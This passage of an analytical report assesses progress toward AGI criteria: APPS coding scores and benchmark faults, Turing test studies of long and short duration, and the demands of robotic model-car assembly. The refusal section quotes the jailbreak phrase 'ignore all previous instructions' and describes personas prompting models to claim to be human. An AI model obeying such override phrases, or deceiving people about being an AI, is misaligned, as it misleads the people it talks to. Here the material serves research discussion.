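| Nov 2024 | GPT-4o | 43.5% | Yes | No, probably 46 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Nov 2024 | GPT-4o with LPW | 65.2% | Yes, after corrections | No, probably 46 | Papers With Code 2 |
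| Mar 2026 | GPT-4o in a three-part system | 77.5% | Yes, after up to three rounds | Probably not | Zeng and colleagues |

Researchers still use APPS. *MAS-OPD* (2026), a September paper on training groups of cooperating models, includes it among six benchmarks. But many recent papers report one score for all of APPS, which can't be used to check Barnett's criterion. *AgentConductor* (2026), for example, reports 58.8% without breaking it down by difficulty level.

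### Is there a score above 90%?

Neither of the two candidate scores shows that a system has met the test. Zeng and colleagues report 92.1%, but on introductory problems. Wizwand, which collects results from many papers, lists a top-1 score of 91.2% for "APPS" without naming a paper, a level or a set of problems, so that could easily be an introductory score too. The site also lists a "pass rate" of 81.95% for "APPS Intermediate", but "pass rate" can mean the share of test cases passed. Wizwand isn't a reliable guide to the best interview-level score, since its page for that level still has Codex's 2.64% from 2021 at the top.

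No published result shows a system meeting the threshold. This is only weak evidence that systems can't meet it, because the best published results come from running GPT-4o inside increasingly elaborate procedures, and newer models are much better at programming.

The lack of data has affected another Metaculus question, opened in August 2022, which asks for the best top-1 score on the introductory problems in each year from 2022 to 2025. One year resolved at 7.08% and another at 54.5%. Forecasting closed in September 2025 and resolution was scheduled for the end of that year, but the question was still unresolved in June 2026.

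The likely reason developers haven't published scores is that they prefer newer benchmarks, partly because APPS has so many faults. Cost doesn't explain it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that running GPT-3 on all 5,000 test problems would cost about $500. Reasoning models write far more text for each problem, but a large laboratory could still easily afford to run them.

### What the faults do to the ceiling

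Test cases can reject a correct program when a problem has more than one correct answer. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that their test cases never do this, since they came from websites with many users, but two of the sample problems in their paper are of this kind. In one, the program must colour the connections in a network, using as few colours as possible, so that no two connections that meet have the same colour. If the network has just two connections, and they meet at a point, the first can be red and the second blue, or the other way round. A website can use a special checker that accepts both answers, but a grader that compares the output with one stored answer will reject one of them.

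*LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators* (2023) found that some of the human-written solutions supplied with APPS fail the benchmark's own test cases. Some of these solutions are incorrect or in the wrong programming language. More often, the problem has several correct answers, such as a list in any order, and the test cases accept only one. It also found that some source websites supplied too few test cases or none. The researchers excluded the problems from those sites, which left about 3,800 of the 5,000 test problems.

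The grading code has also caused trouble. *RLTF* (2023), a method for training models on test results, had to run each test as a separate process to keep the main program from getting stuck.

No one seems to have published a count of the faulty problems at interview level, so the ceiling is a rough estimate. Suppose 10% of the problems have several correct answers, a correct program matches the stored answers on a third of those, and another 2% are unusable for other reasons. A perfect programmer would then lose 0.10 × 2/3 + 0.02, or about 8.7 points, and score about 91%. If 5% have several correct answers and 1% are unusable, the ceiling is about 96%. With 15% and 3%, it is 87%. These inputs are guesses, but they make it quite plausible that the ceiling is close to Barnett's threshold.

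Even a ceiling above 90% would make the criterion harder to meet. To reach 90% overall, a system would have to solve about 94.7% of the sound problems if the ceiling were 95%, and nearly 99% if it were 91%. If the ceiling were below 90%, no human could meet the criterion either, although Barnett required all four tests to be "completable by at least some humans".

Test cases that are too lenient push scores the other way. In the test set, 890 problems have only two test cases and 765 have only three, together a third of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the GPT-Neo programs that had passed these problems. Of the 12 programs that passed two test cases, 8 were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three. The team reported a false-positive rate below 1% because they divided by the number of problems the model had not truly solved. DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation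 with AlphaCode* (2022) calls the APPS false-positive rate high. Both descriptions fit the results, since few wrong programs passed but they made up half of the 18 passes.

A strong model would probably benefit more, because its wrong programs are usually nearly right. Suppose a model wrote wrong programs for 15% of the interview-level problems, a third of those problems had only two or three test cases, and half of the wrong programs for them passed. The model's score would rise by 2.5 points. This could make up for some of the points it loses when the grader rejects correct programs.

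The time limit also matters, and the criterion doesn't specify one. Inspect Evals allows 120 seconds, while the original websites typically allow a few seconds, so a correct but slow program might pass under the first limit and fail under the second. Python is slow, which makes strict limits harder to meet. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 40% of the problems in C++, a much faster language, and 32% in Python. The difference could also reflect how well the model writes each language.

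### Evidence from other programming problems

The best substitute for a new APPS score is LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder, all of which also supplied problems to APPS. Its developers add new problems in dated releases, so testers can reduce contamination by using ones that appeared after a model's training data ended. CodeSOTA's *Coding Benchmarks* lists top-1 scores, as of April 2026, of 91.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 90.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 85% for GPT-5 and 79% for xAI's Grok 4. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench*, a database entry covering 1,055 problems and 72 models, doesn't yet classify the benchmark as saturated.

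A model that solves more than 90% of LiveCodeBench with one submission per problem is very likely able to solve more than 90% of the sound interview-level problems in APPS, since LiveCodeBench includes hard contest problems as well as easy ones. It could still fall short of 90% on the full set because of the faulty test cases, and LiveCodeBench results can't be used to estimate how much those lower the score. Contamination probably raises the model's score on APPS, because the problems and many solutions have been public for years.

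Other results are less encouraging. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) compares two models on 315 problems. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 62.2% when it answered directly and 63.5% when prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4o solved 46.0% directly, close to its 43.5% on the small APPS sample. If the two sets are about equally hard, Sonnet 4.6 would score in the low sixties on APPS with a simple prompt.

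That comparison is fragile because the APPS figure rests on perhaps 46 problems and small changes in procedure matter. GPT-4o's score on the 315 problems fell by nine points when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 would also do better with the kind of system that Zeng and colleagues built, which cut GPT-4o's failures from 56.5% of problems to 22.5%, a reduction of about 60%. The same reduction would raise a score of 63.5% to about 85%, and a model would need to score about 75% on its own to reach 90%. These estimates are optimistic, since better procedures can't remove failures caused by faulty test cases.

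Scores also depend heavily on the mix of difficulties. In *OJBench*, o3-mini solved 84% of the easy problems, 45% of the medium ones and 7% of the hard ones. LiveCodeBench Pro, another 2025 collection, consists of harder contest problems, and at its launch no model solved any in the hardest group. Low scores on such collections come mostly from problems beyond interview level, and they are weak evidence of performance on APPS.

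The most striking result came from the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that its models had solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team, and Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved 10. These problems are much harder than most interview-level ones, so a lack of skill seems unlikely to keep such a system below 90% on APPS.

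However, contestants can submit again after a rejection. OpenAI said that its first submission was right for eleven of the twelve problems, which is the figure closest to Barnett's top-1 rule, and that the hardest problem took nine submissions. Twelve problems is a very small sample, the test cases were carefully checked, and the companies probably used far more computing on each problem than anyone would use on each of 3,000 APPS problems. The result is good evidence of ability but not evidence about the APPS answer key.

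Forecasters also expected rapid progress on harder problems. In July 2025, a 2021 Metaculus question on when an AI would be able to solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems on its first try had a median forecast of April 2027, with 140 forecasters. The lower quartile was July 2025, so they gave a 25% chance that an AI had already done this or was about to. The question opened a month after the APPS benchmark appeared, and its title uses the name of the benchmark's hardest level without mentioning APPS.

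In late 2026, the leading systems could most likely solve well over 90% of the sound interview-level problems and would score slightly above or below 90% on the full set. A run on all 3,000 problems would settle the matter. A system that scored 88% would miss the written threshold even if its developers could show that most of its failures came from faulty test cases. A sympathetic committee might then have to decide whether the threshold was meant to measure programming or agreement with the stored answers.

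## Has any system passed a two-hour adversarial Turing test?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test like the one the strong question describes, in which judges spend two hours trying to expose a machine that can also send them pictures and sound. Language models have passed shorter Turing tests, in which ordinary people typed to them for five or fifteen minutes. In the best-known of these, the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

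A Turing test needs judges and human participants, whereas a developer can score a model on MMLU without involving anyone outside the company. The result of a Turing test depends on who these people are, what they know about language models and how hard they try.

### What the clause leaves open

The criteria on Manifold don't define what has to last two hours. It could be each judge's conversation with the machine, or a session in which the judge talks to a machine and a person at the same time, splitting their attention about equally. It could even be the whole event, with ten judges taking twelve minutes each, although that would defeat the purpose of asking for a long test.

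The clause allows images and audio files, so a judge could ask for a photo of the participant's kitchen or a voice message, but it doesn't require live calls. Organisers could argue that a text-only test was "sufficiently similar", and Metaculus's administrators would have to decide how much the missing media mattered.

The clause instructs judges to ask difficult questions but sets no standard for their skill. Someone who signed up online for a small payment could do that, and so could a researcher who looks for flaws in language models for a living. The clause also doesn't require the human participants to make an effort. A bored participant who answers every question with "idk" makes the test much easier for the machine to pass.

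The missing pass mark is the biggest gap. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that Turing's figures of five minutes of questioning and 70%, which people sometimes quote as the standard, come from his prediction about machines around the year 2000 and were not part of his criterion. The administrators would have to choose a pass mark themselves, probably after seeing the result, unless a developer's statement or a committee vote resolved the question without a live test.

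### Two designs with a pass mark

The best-known rules for a two-hour test come from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which the Long Now Foundation administers. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the procedure in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview four candidates by text message for two hours per candidate, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. Three of the candidates are humans whom the judges don't know, and the fourth is the computer. All the candidates may invent life histories, so a judge can't expose the computer merely by showing that its story is false.

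The computer has to satisfy two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans. For example, if the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 3, its median is 3. If the humans' medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer satisfies the second condition because its median is higher than two of theirs.

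A computer that nobody could tell from a person would still fail the ranking condition in many trials, because luck would often put it below two of the humans. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

Barnett wrote a Metaculus question about this bet in May 2020, three months before the strong question, so his two-hour figure may well come from the bet. In July 2022 he opened another question, which he recommended as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI than an earlier one of his. It requires a "long, informed, adversarial" test. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours of conversation with the judges. "Informed" means that every judge and human participant has an expert's understanding of current AI and how it fails. The human participants must also do their best to show that they are human.

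The AI passes this later test if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans, 20% is one person, so the AI passes if at least half of the judges guess that one of the humans is the machine. A judge guessing at random among the six would pick the AI one time in six, so the AI could pass even if judges identified it three times as often as chance. Barnett's later question has much stricter rules about who takes part than the bet does, but a more lenient pass mark.

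Forecasters seem to regard the requirement for experts as the greater obstacle. In an October 2025 copy of *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), 525 forecasters together put the chance that a computer passes the bet's test in time at 85%. On Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), the median at about the same time was 10 May 2029, which implies only a little over a 50% chance by the end of that year. The second question had 175 forecasters, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

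That median had moved five months later since February 2025, when it was 4 December 2028. A first version of the study in which GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games appeared in March 2025, between the two forecasts, so it evidently did little to persuade these forecasters that a system would soon pass the long test. The lower quartile in October 2025 was 9 November 2026, and that date has passed without a published test of this kind.

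### The five-minute tests

Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who began this work at the University of California San Diego, have run the main series of controlled tests. In the first, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), people on a public website judged whether their conversation partner was human. They judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7% of games, and real people in only 66%.

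Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, repeated the comparison under controlled conditions, with five-minute conversations. Judges decided that GPT-4 was human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. *Who are you?* summarises a much larger but looser test in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games and 60% of games against bots.

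In all of these tests, the judge talked to only one partner and had to decide whether it was human. In Turing's original three-party version, the judge questions a human and a machine and decides which is which. This is usually harder for the machine, because the judge can compare its answers with a real person's and knows that exactly one of the two is human. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

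Jones and Bergen (2026) used this format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge typed to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose which one they thought was human. A machine that judges could not tell from a person would win about half of its games.

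The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. They also included the game's instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona, and the models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

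With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa 38%. GPT-4o, which had only the basic prompt, won 21%, about the same as ELIZA's 23%. GPT-4.5's 73% is based on 254 games, so its margin of error is about five or six points. It won more than half of its games in both groups, with 69% among the undergraduates and 76% on Prolific.

Because the prompt was important, it is reasonable to doubt how much the models did by themselves. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. This hardly matters for the Metaculus question, because the clause doesn't forbid prompts and every such model needs some instruction to play the part.

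A more serious problem is that few of the judges behaved like the adversaries Barnett describes. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. ELIZA's 23% win rate also suggests a lot of careless or confused judging. Many who chose ELIZA did so because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. Judges would produce the same win rate if they guessed at random in nearly half of the games and recognised ELIZA in the rest.

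Calling 73% a pass is also odd, because the two witnesses were in one sense easy to tell apart. A judge who knew about this result could choose the witness who seemed less human and be right almost three-quarters of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so two real people would not split the verdicts evenly either. That is a fair defence, but the result also suggests that judges could improve quickly if someone told them after each game whether they had been right.

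### Longer tests

Jones and Bergen ran another test with fifteen-minute games to answer the complaint that five minutes is too short. In it, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The number of messages in a game made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

However, LLaMa and ELIZA both did worse in the fifteen-minute Prolific test than in the five-minute one. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is large enough to rule out chance, and the judges in the second test may have known more about chatbots by then. If LLaMa's drop is real and it lost nine points each time the length tripled, it would win about 38% of games at two hours. This extrapolation from two points is crude, but it illustrates that a model that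 passes at fifteen minutes won't necessarily pass at two hours.

The test that comes closest to two hours took place in Finland in May 2026, with games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail, partly because models learn from much less Finnish text than English. Each judge put written questions to a person and the model, saw both answers at once, and guessed which was human after each question and again at the end. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right at the end, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

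Those games contained little conversation for their length. Participants acted as judge and respondent at the same time, and judges asked about five questions each on average. The fifteen-minute games had 22 messages per conversation, which at the same pace would be about 176 in two hours. The Finnish result is therefore better evidence of how a model handles language and culture than of whether it can keep up the imitation in a long conversation. It also shows that a model can write its own persona. When the researchers described the experiment and asked for a suitable prompt, the model wrote one about a young Finn who types quickly on a phone, sometimes forgets details and avoids lists. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model.

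| Published | Test | Length | Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Jones and Bergen, one partner | 5 minutes | GPT-4 | 54% (real people 67%) |
| 2026 | Jones and Bergen, human and machine together | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% |
| 2026 | Same | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, persona | 73% |
| 2026 | Same | 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% |
| 2026 | Same | 15 minutes | GPT-5, persona | 59% |
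| 2026 | Same | 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% |
| 2026 | Segersven and Henttonen, human and machine together | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | ChatGPT 5.2, persona it wrote itself | 48% of decided verdicts |

Other studies test something further from Barnett's clause. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read finished group discussions and picked out the human ones 61% of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge, but participants couldn't question anyone. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with people, using 1,916 human judges, on three language tasks, including conversation, and three vision tasks, such as estimating colours. These were separate tasks, whereas Barnett's clause would let a judge mix pictures, sound and questions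 in one long conversation.

### What two hours could expose

A machine would probably have more trouble staying consistent than remembering the conversation. If messages had the 300-character limit that Jones and Bergen set, 176 of them would come to about 10,000 words at most, and current language models can process far more than that at once. But the machine also has to invent a life and add to it for two hours without contradicting itself or the real world. A judge could ask early on which school the participant went to and, an hour later, ask about the bus route. A person could answer from memory, but a machine would have to make up a route that fits the map.

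The machine also has to hide what it knows. In the 2026 study, some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who chose a witness as the human because that witness didn't know something an AI should know. A machine playing a nineteen-year-old would have to be mediocre at most subjects in a believable pattern, and a judge with two hours can test many of them. The machine's speed is easier to hide. Jones and Bergen delayed its messages according to their length, and a system could as easily wait ten minutes before commenting on a long article.

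Questions about ordinary human experience, such as being in love, were among the least effective in that study, probably because models are trained on a great deal of writing about it. Specialist judges may do better. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, which only a climber would notice.

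Requests for pictures and recordings might expose more than any of this. A person can photograph the view from the window in a few seconds, then photograph it again from another angle with a shoe on the sill. A machine would have to generate both pictures and keep every object in place. It might also have to generate a voice message that sounds as if it was recorded in that room. Image and voice generators might well manage this by now, but no published conversation test has included such requests.

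A small weakness can also matter more in a longer test. Suppose a machine has a 2% chance of giving itself away in each reply and writes half the messages. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's tests, it would write about 4 replies in five minutes, 11 in fifteen minutes and 88 in two hours. The chance of at least one slip in n replies is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which gives 8%, 20% and 83% for the three lengths. Real slips aren't independent, and a machine that copes with the first forty questions will probably cope with most of the rest. But judges looking for a weakness can return to whatever topic produced an odd answer. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) makes the related argument that the weak question's Turing test is the hardest of its four conditions because it is the only adversarial one.

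### Would refusals give the machine away?

Some forecasters think a judge could identify a mainstream chatbot with one question, such as how to make a chemical weapon. Developers train chatbots to refuse such requests, and the refusals have a recognisable, lecturing tone. On this view, more intelligent models would still fail the test.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because most people couldn't explain how to make a chemical weapon and many would refuse to try. The chatbot's tone gives it away, and a persona can change that tone. A persona can also change how the chatbot answers "are you an AI?", which judges asked in 19% of the games in the 2026 study. The prompt that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for the Finnish test told the model to reply that it was human.

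A better test is to ask for something that most people would say without hesitation but a safety-trained model might not, such as a crude joke about a politician. The Prolific judges asked witnesses to say something taboo more often than the undergraduates did, yet models fooled the Prolific judges more often. This is only weak evidence that the trick fails, because the two groups differed in other ways and human witnesses may also have balked at the request. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried "jailbreaks", messages such as "ignore all previous instructions" that are meant to make a model drop its role. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better at the game.

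Jones and Bergen argue that developers could also train a model to impersonate people, so that it needs no special prompt. Such training could remove the lecturing tone and make the model resist jailbreaks. The remaining obstacle is motivation. Jones told UC San Diego that the Turing test is "a game about lying for the models", and a company that teaches its chatbot to be honest about being an AI has little reason to build a version that lies for two hours. Outsiders could train one from a model with public weights, such as LLaMa, but they would have to show that it could also pass the other three tests.

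### How many judges would settle it?

Suppose 30 judges each spend two hours with a human and a machine, and 15 of them judge the machine to be the human. The standard error of that 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 32% to 68%. The result is consistent with a machine that judges can't tell from a person, but also with one that they correctly identify about two times in three.

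This matters because researchers often count a machine as passing if the result doesn't differ significantly from chance, and a small test makes that easier. If judges could spot the machine 65% of the time, at least 21 of 30 verdicts would have to be right for the result to differ significantly from chance at the usual 5% level. The probability of that is about 36%, so the machine would pass almost two times in three. The Finnish test has this weakness, because 17 right verdicts out of 33 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 34% to 69%.

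With 300 judges, the interval around 50% would shrink to about 44% to 56%. If each judge and each human witness gave two hours, the test would take 1,200 hours of people's time, or $24,000 at $20 an hour. Experts would cost more and be harder to find, especially for Barnett's later question, which requires them as both judges and human witnesses. But a large AI company could easily afford the test, so cost doesn't explain why nobody has published one.

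If someone held a two-hour adversarial test in late 2026 with judges recruited online, a leading model with a good persona would have a reasonable chance of winning about half of its games. Against people who test language models for a living, it would probably lose unless its developers had trained it for the test. Judges who knew more about language models did better in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, while self-reported knowledge made no consistent difference in 2026. But ordinary participants' ratings of their own knowledge are a poor guide to how well specialists could do, and specialists would start with the jailbreaks and strange messages that few of the 2026 judges tried.

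## What would assembling the model car demand of a robot?

The car test is the only one of the four in which the system has to handle physical objects. The car is a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari that Gilles Villeneuve and Jody Scheckter drove in the 1979 Formula One season. An adult can build it with a screwdriver, tweezers and glue, but doing so takes several hundred small steps, many with parts only a few millimetres across.

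### The kit

De Agostini first released the kit in 2014 as a "partwork", a product that arrives in instalments, according to *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, an entry in the Scalemates model database. Centauria and Agora Models have also sold it, so their instructions apply to the same car. The kit was still available around 2021, the year Barnett specified. Tom Spiro wrote in a March 2021 forum thread, *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4*, that he had just received all of it.

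The finished car is 55 cm long and weighs 2.65 kg. Agora Models' *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* puts the number of parts at about 450. The body and chassis are die-cast metal, and most of the details are plastic. The car has working steering and suspension.

The instructions come in twelve booklets. The first is Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), and the later ones include Agora Models' *The Legendary 1970s F1 Ferrari*. They divide the work into 112 stages, each with a parts list and a few photographs with numbered captions. Nine of the booklets cover 83 stages and contain 524 numbered steps, so the whole kit probably has about 700.

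The number of steps is only a rough measure of the work. In some steps the builder only looks at a part, while in one step of stage 15 the builder connects the leads of all twelve spark plugs. A complete car also needs fewer than 700 steps, because most of the last ten stages are for fitting an alternative rear wing and rain tyres and building two display stands.

Agora's specification gives no building time. If a step takes two to five minutes on average, 700 steps would take a person very roughly 25 to 60 hours, plus drying time for the glue and decals. Amalgam Collection's *Ferrari 312 T4* gives a figure of over 450 hours, but that is for a different replica of the same car, with thousands of parts, which craftsmen build and weather by hand.

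### Following the instructions

Many of the captions tell the builder to fit a part "as shown", and only the photograph, with its circles and arrows, makes clear which way round the part goes. A robot has to match a photograph of someone else's half-built car to the parts in front of it, which may be lying at a different angle.

The robot also has to remember what it did much earlier, because the parts that arrive with one stage are often for a later one. In stage 47, for instance, the builder needs wire from stage 18 and a pair of brake lines that went on in stage 39 and came off in stage 41.

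The instructions also contain mistakes. In stage 71 of the booklet from Agora Models, the builder attaches the left rear suspension with three type G screws, which are 1.8 mm thick. The caption in stage 72 gives the same method for the right side, but with type D screws, which are 2.0 mm thick. This is almost certainly a misprint, since four type G screws come with the right-hand part. A person would probably find that the screw didn't fit and look back at the left side. A robot that followed the text literally could ruin the thread.

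### Telling small parts apart and fitting them

Agora supplies a sample pack of 16 types of screw used in the car, the smallest of which is 1.7 mm thick and 3 mm long. Types J and N are both silver, round-headed, 2.3 mm thick and 5 mm long, and differ only in their threads. Type J has a coarse thread that cuts its own groove in plastic, and type N has a fine one for metal holes that already have a thread. The two would look identical to a camera above the table, so the robot would have to examine them closely from the side or keep them sorted from the start. At least three more types of screw appear in the last booklet.

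The engine has two sets of six intake trumpets that increase slightly in height, and the builder identifies them by the numbers on their packaging. Once they are loose on the table, a robot would have to measure them to tell them apart. Chrome and clear plastic parts are also difficult because the depth cameras many robots use often give poor readings on shiny or transparent surfaces.

When a robot picks up a part this small, the gripper usually covers it and often the hole as well, so the robot has to rely on touch for the last millimetre. Some steps also need two hands. In stage 64, the builder holds the rear axle in place while lowering a support over it. In other steps, the builder has to turn the car upside down without crushing the delicate mesh on the trumpets.

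The designers made alignment easier by giving many pins a semicircular shape that fits its hole only one way round. But the holes can be so tight that Agora advises widening them with a file or a drill bit if a trumpet won't go on. When a part won't go in, the robot has to work out whether the part is the wrong way round and needs turning, or the hole is too small and needs filing. Pushing harder could break something in either case.

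The builder also can't always push a part in as far as it will go. In stage 12 the two halves of the engine have to be pressed together with some force, but in stage 104 of the Agora Models booklet the builder has to stop about a millimetre short to leave room for the next piece.

Tightening screws takes similar judgement. Centauria tells the builder to tighten the front wheel's screw fully and then loosen it by half a turn so that the wheel can rotate. On one of the brakes, the builder loosens the screw by a quarter turn. Agora Models warns that too much force on a screw in the rear suspension could damage a joint. A robot could use a screwdriver that stops at a set torque, or twisting force, but the right setting varies from joint to joint. A screw in plastic also meets resistance from the moment it starts cutting its thread, so resistance alone doesn't show that the screw is fully in.

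### Tubes, belts and decals

The flexible parts are probably the hardest for a robot. It can easily predict the position of a metal bracket it is holding, but a thin tube bends under its own weight, springs back when released and buckles when the robot pushes its end onto a pin.

The engine has 13 ignition leads and 13 fuel lines. Most are 80 or 100 mm long, and nearly all have a set route. The ignition leads, for example, have to pass in front of the trumpets and below a flange. In stage 21 of the Agora Models booklet, the builder runs a rubber pipe under the main cooling pipe and a rod, then passes another hose under the ignition leads. Each new tube makes the space more crowded, and fitting it could pull an earlier one off its pin.

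Other flexible parts need their own techniques. For the front brakes, Agora Models suggests putting a 124 mm wire inside each 130 mm line so that the line holds its shape when bent. The builder threads the seat belts through openings in the seat. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 11*, the builder tidies the cables with tweezers and fixes a line in place with two-sided tape.

The builder soaks each decal for the front spoiler for about 30 seconds, slides it off its backing sheet, moves it into position with a cotton bud and lets it dry for several hours. Plastic glue doesn't stick to chrome, so the builder then has to scrape the chrome off where the spoiler meets its brackets without scratching the new decals.

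### Noticing mistakes and undoing them

Most stages end with a photograph of the result, which the builder is supposed to compare with the model to find and correct any differences. A robot could do the same with its camera, but only for mistakes that are still visible. The four fuel-line connectors are stacked, so if the robot attached a line from the bottom one to the wrong injector and noticed only after adding the rest, it might have to remove three connectors and nine lines to correct it.

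The builder must sometimes remove parts even when nothing has gone wrong. In stage 106, the builder removes the rear wing, the exhaust supports and the shock absorbers, installs a new suspension support, and then refits the shock absorbers with their old screws.

Many stages of the kit include a spare screw, so a builder can lose one and still finish the stage. But there are no spare trumpets, and a builder who cuts a fuel line too short or glues a seat-belt buckle on backwards may not be able to fix the mistake.

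### What would count as passing?

The Metaculus criteria describe the test in a few loose phrases, and the result could depend on how people read them.

The system must have "general robotic capabilities", which the criteria define only as the type that would enable it to build the car. A robot that had practised on this one kit for months and could build nothing else should fail under the clause about a unified system, even if it built the car successfully. Practice alone shouldn't disqualify a robot, since a hobbyist would also do better the second time. The best check would be to give the robot an unfamiliar kit of similar difficulty.

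"Appropriate actuators" gives developers a lot of freedom with hardware. They could use arms of any shape, a powered screwdriver and tiny tweezers, since the instructions expect a person to use tools too. A vice or padded stand to hold the car seems equally acceptable. A custom fixture, shaped so that each part can only go in the right place, is more doubtful because it aligns the parts for the robot. A fixture that is useless for any other kit arguably belongs with the specialised sub-systems that Barnett wanted to exclude.

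The robot must also work "autonomously". A person could reasonably open the packs and lay out the parts for each stage, because the kit arrives sorted by stage. A person who handed the robot the right screw at the right moment would be doing part of the test. Strictly, a person who picked up a screw that had rolled off the table would break the rule too, although a sympathetic committee might overlook it.

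A "satisfactory" car should probably meet the standard of a reasonable customer. Every structural part would be in place, the wheels would turn, the steering would work and there would be no obvious damage. A slightly crooked decal shouldn't matter, nor should skipping the optional painting that makes the car look used.

The phrase "or the equivalent of a" allows a different kit, and some are much easier to assemble. wixy500's *Build Blog* describes a 1:8 Ferrari Formula One car by the Rosso Corporation in which small screws hold about 95% of the parts together. The car has no wiring, and its only plumbing is the water hoses to the radiators. The kit would be hard to reject as an equivalent because it matches the De Agostini kit in scale and subject, but it leaves out most of the flexible parts.

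A large LEGO set is further from the original, because the bricks click together and come apart again, with no screws to tighten, glue to apply or tubes to cut. LEGO's *Ferrari SF-24 F1 Car* is also a 1:8 scale Ferrari Formula One car, and LEGO's *Ferrari Daytona SP3*, a road car at the same scale, has 3,778 pieces, more than eight times as many as the De Agostini kit. Building either would be good evidence that a robot can follow long instructions and keep track of its progress. But neither set is equivalent to the original on a reasonable reading, even though the SF-24 fits the wording quite well.

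The criteria also accept a "sufficiently similar demonstration", which need not involve a car. A robot that built a small gearbox and wired a control panel by following their printed manuals would have shown most of the same skills. Such a demonstration seems much closer to what Barnett wanted than building the LEGO Ferrari.

### How reliable does each step have to be?

Suppose the car takes 200 steps, a low round number for this kit, and the robot completes each with probability p. If the steps are independent and any failure ruins the car, the robot finishes with probability p²⁰⁰. A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes 13% of its cars, and one that succeeds at 99.9% finishes 82%. To finish half, it needs to succeed at about 99.65%.

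The criteria require only one success, so a robot that finishes 13% of its cars would need seven or eight attempts on average. But if the build takes 700 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing a car is about 0.09%, or one success in more than 1,100 attempts. The special edition on Agora's page is limited to 60 sets.

Recovering from mistakes improves the odds much more. If the robot notices every failure and can retry each step once, a step fails for good only when both tries fail. If each try succeeds 99% of the time, that happens once in 10,000 steps, and the robot finishes a 200-step car 98% of the time.

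Noticing every failure is hard, so the table also includes robots that notice only some. If d is the share of failures that the robot notices and can undo, the chance of completing a step is p + (1 − p) × d × p.

| Success on each try | Failures noticed and retried once | Chance of finishing 200 steps | Chance of finishing 700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 13% | 0.09% |
| 99% | Half | 36% | 3% |
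| 99% | Nine in ten | 80% | 47% |
| 99% | All | 98% | 93% |
| 99.9% | None | 82% | 50% |

A robot that fails one step in a hundred but catches and fixes nine in ten of its failures does almost as well as one that fails one step in a thousand and fixes none. Recovering from errors therefore matters as much as precision. It may also be easier to improve, because the test has no time limit and the robot can compare its work with the photograph after every step.

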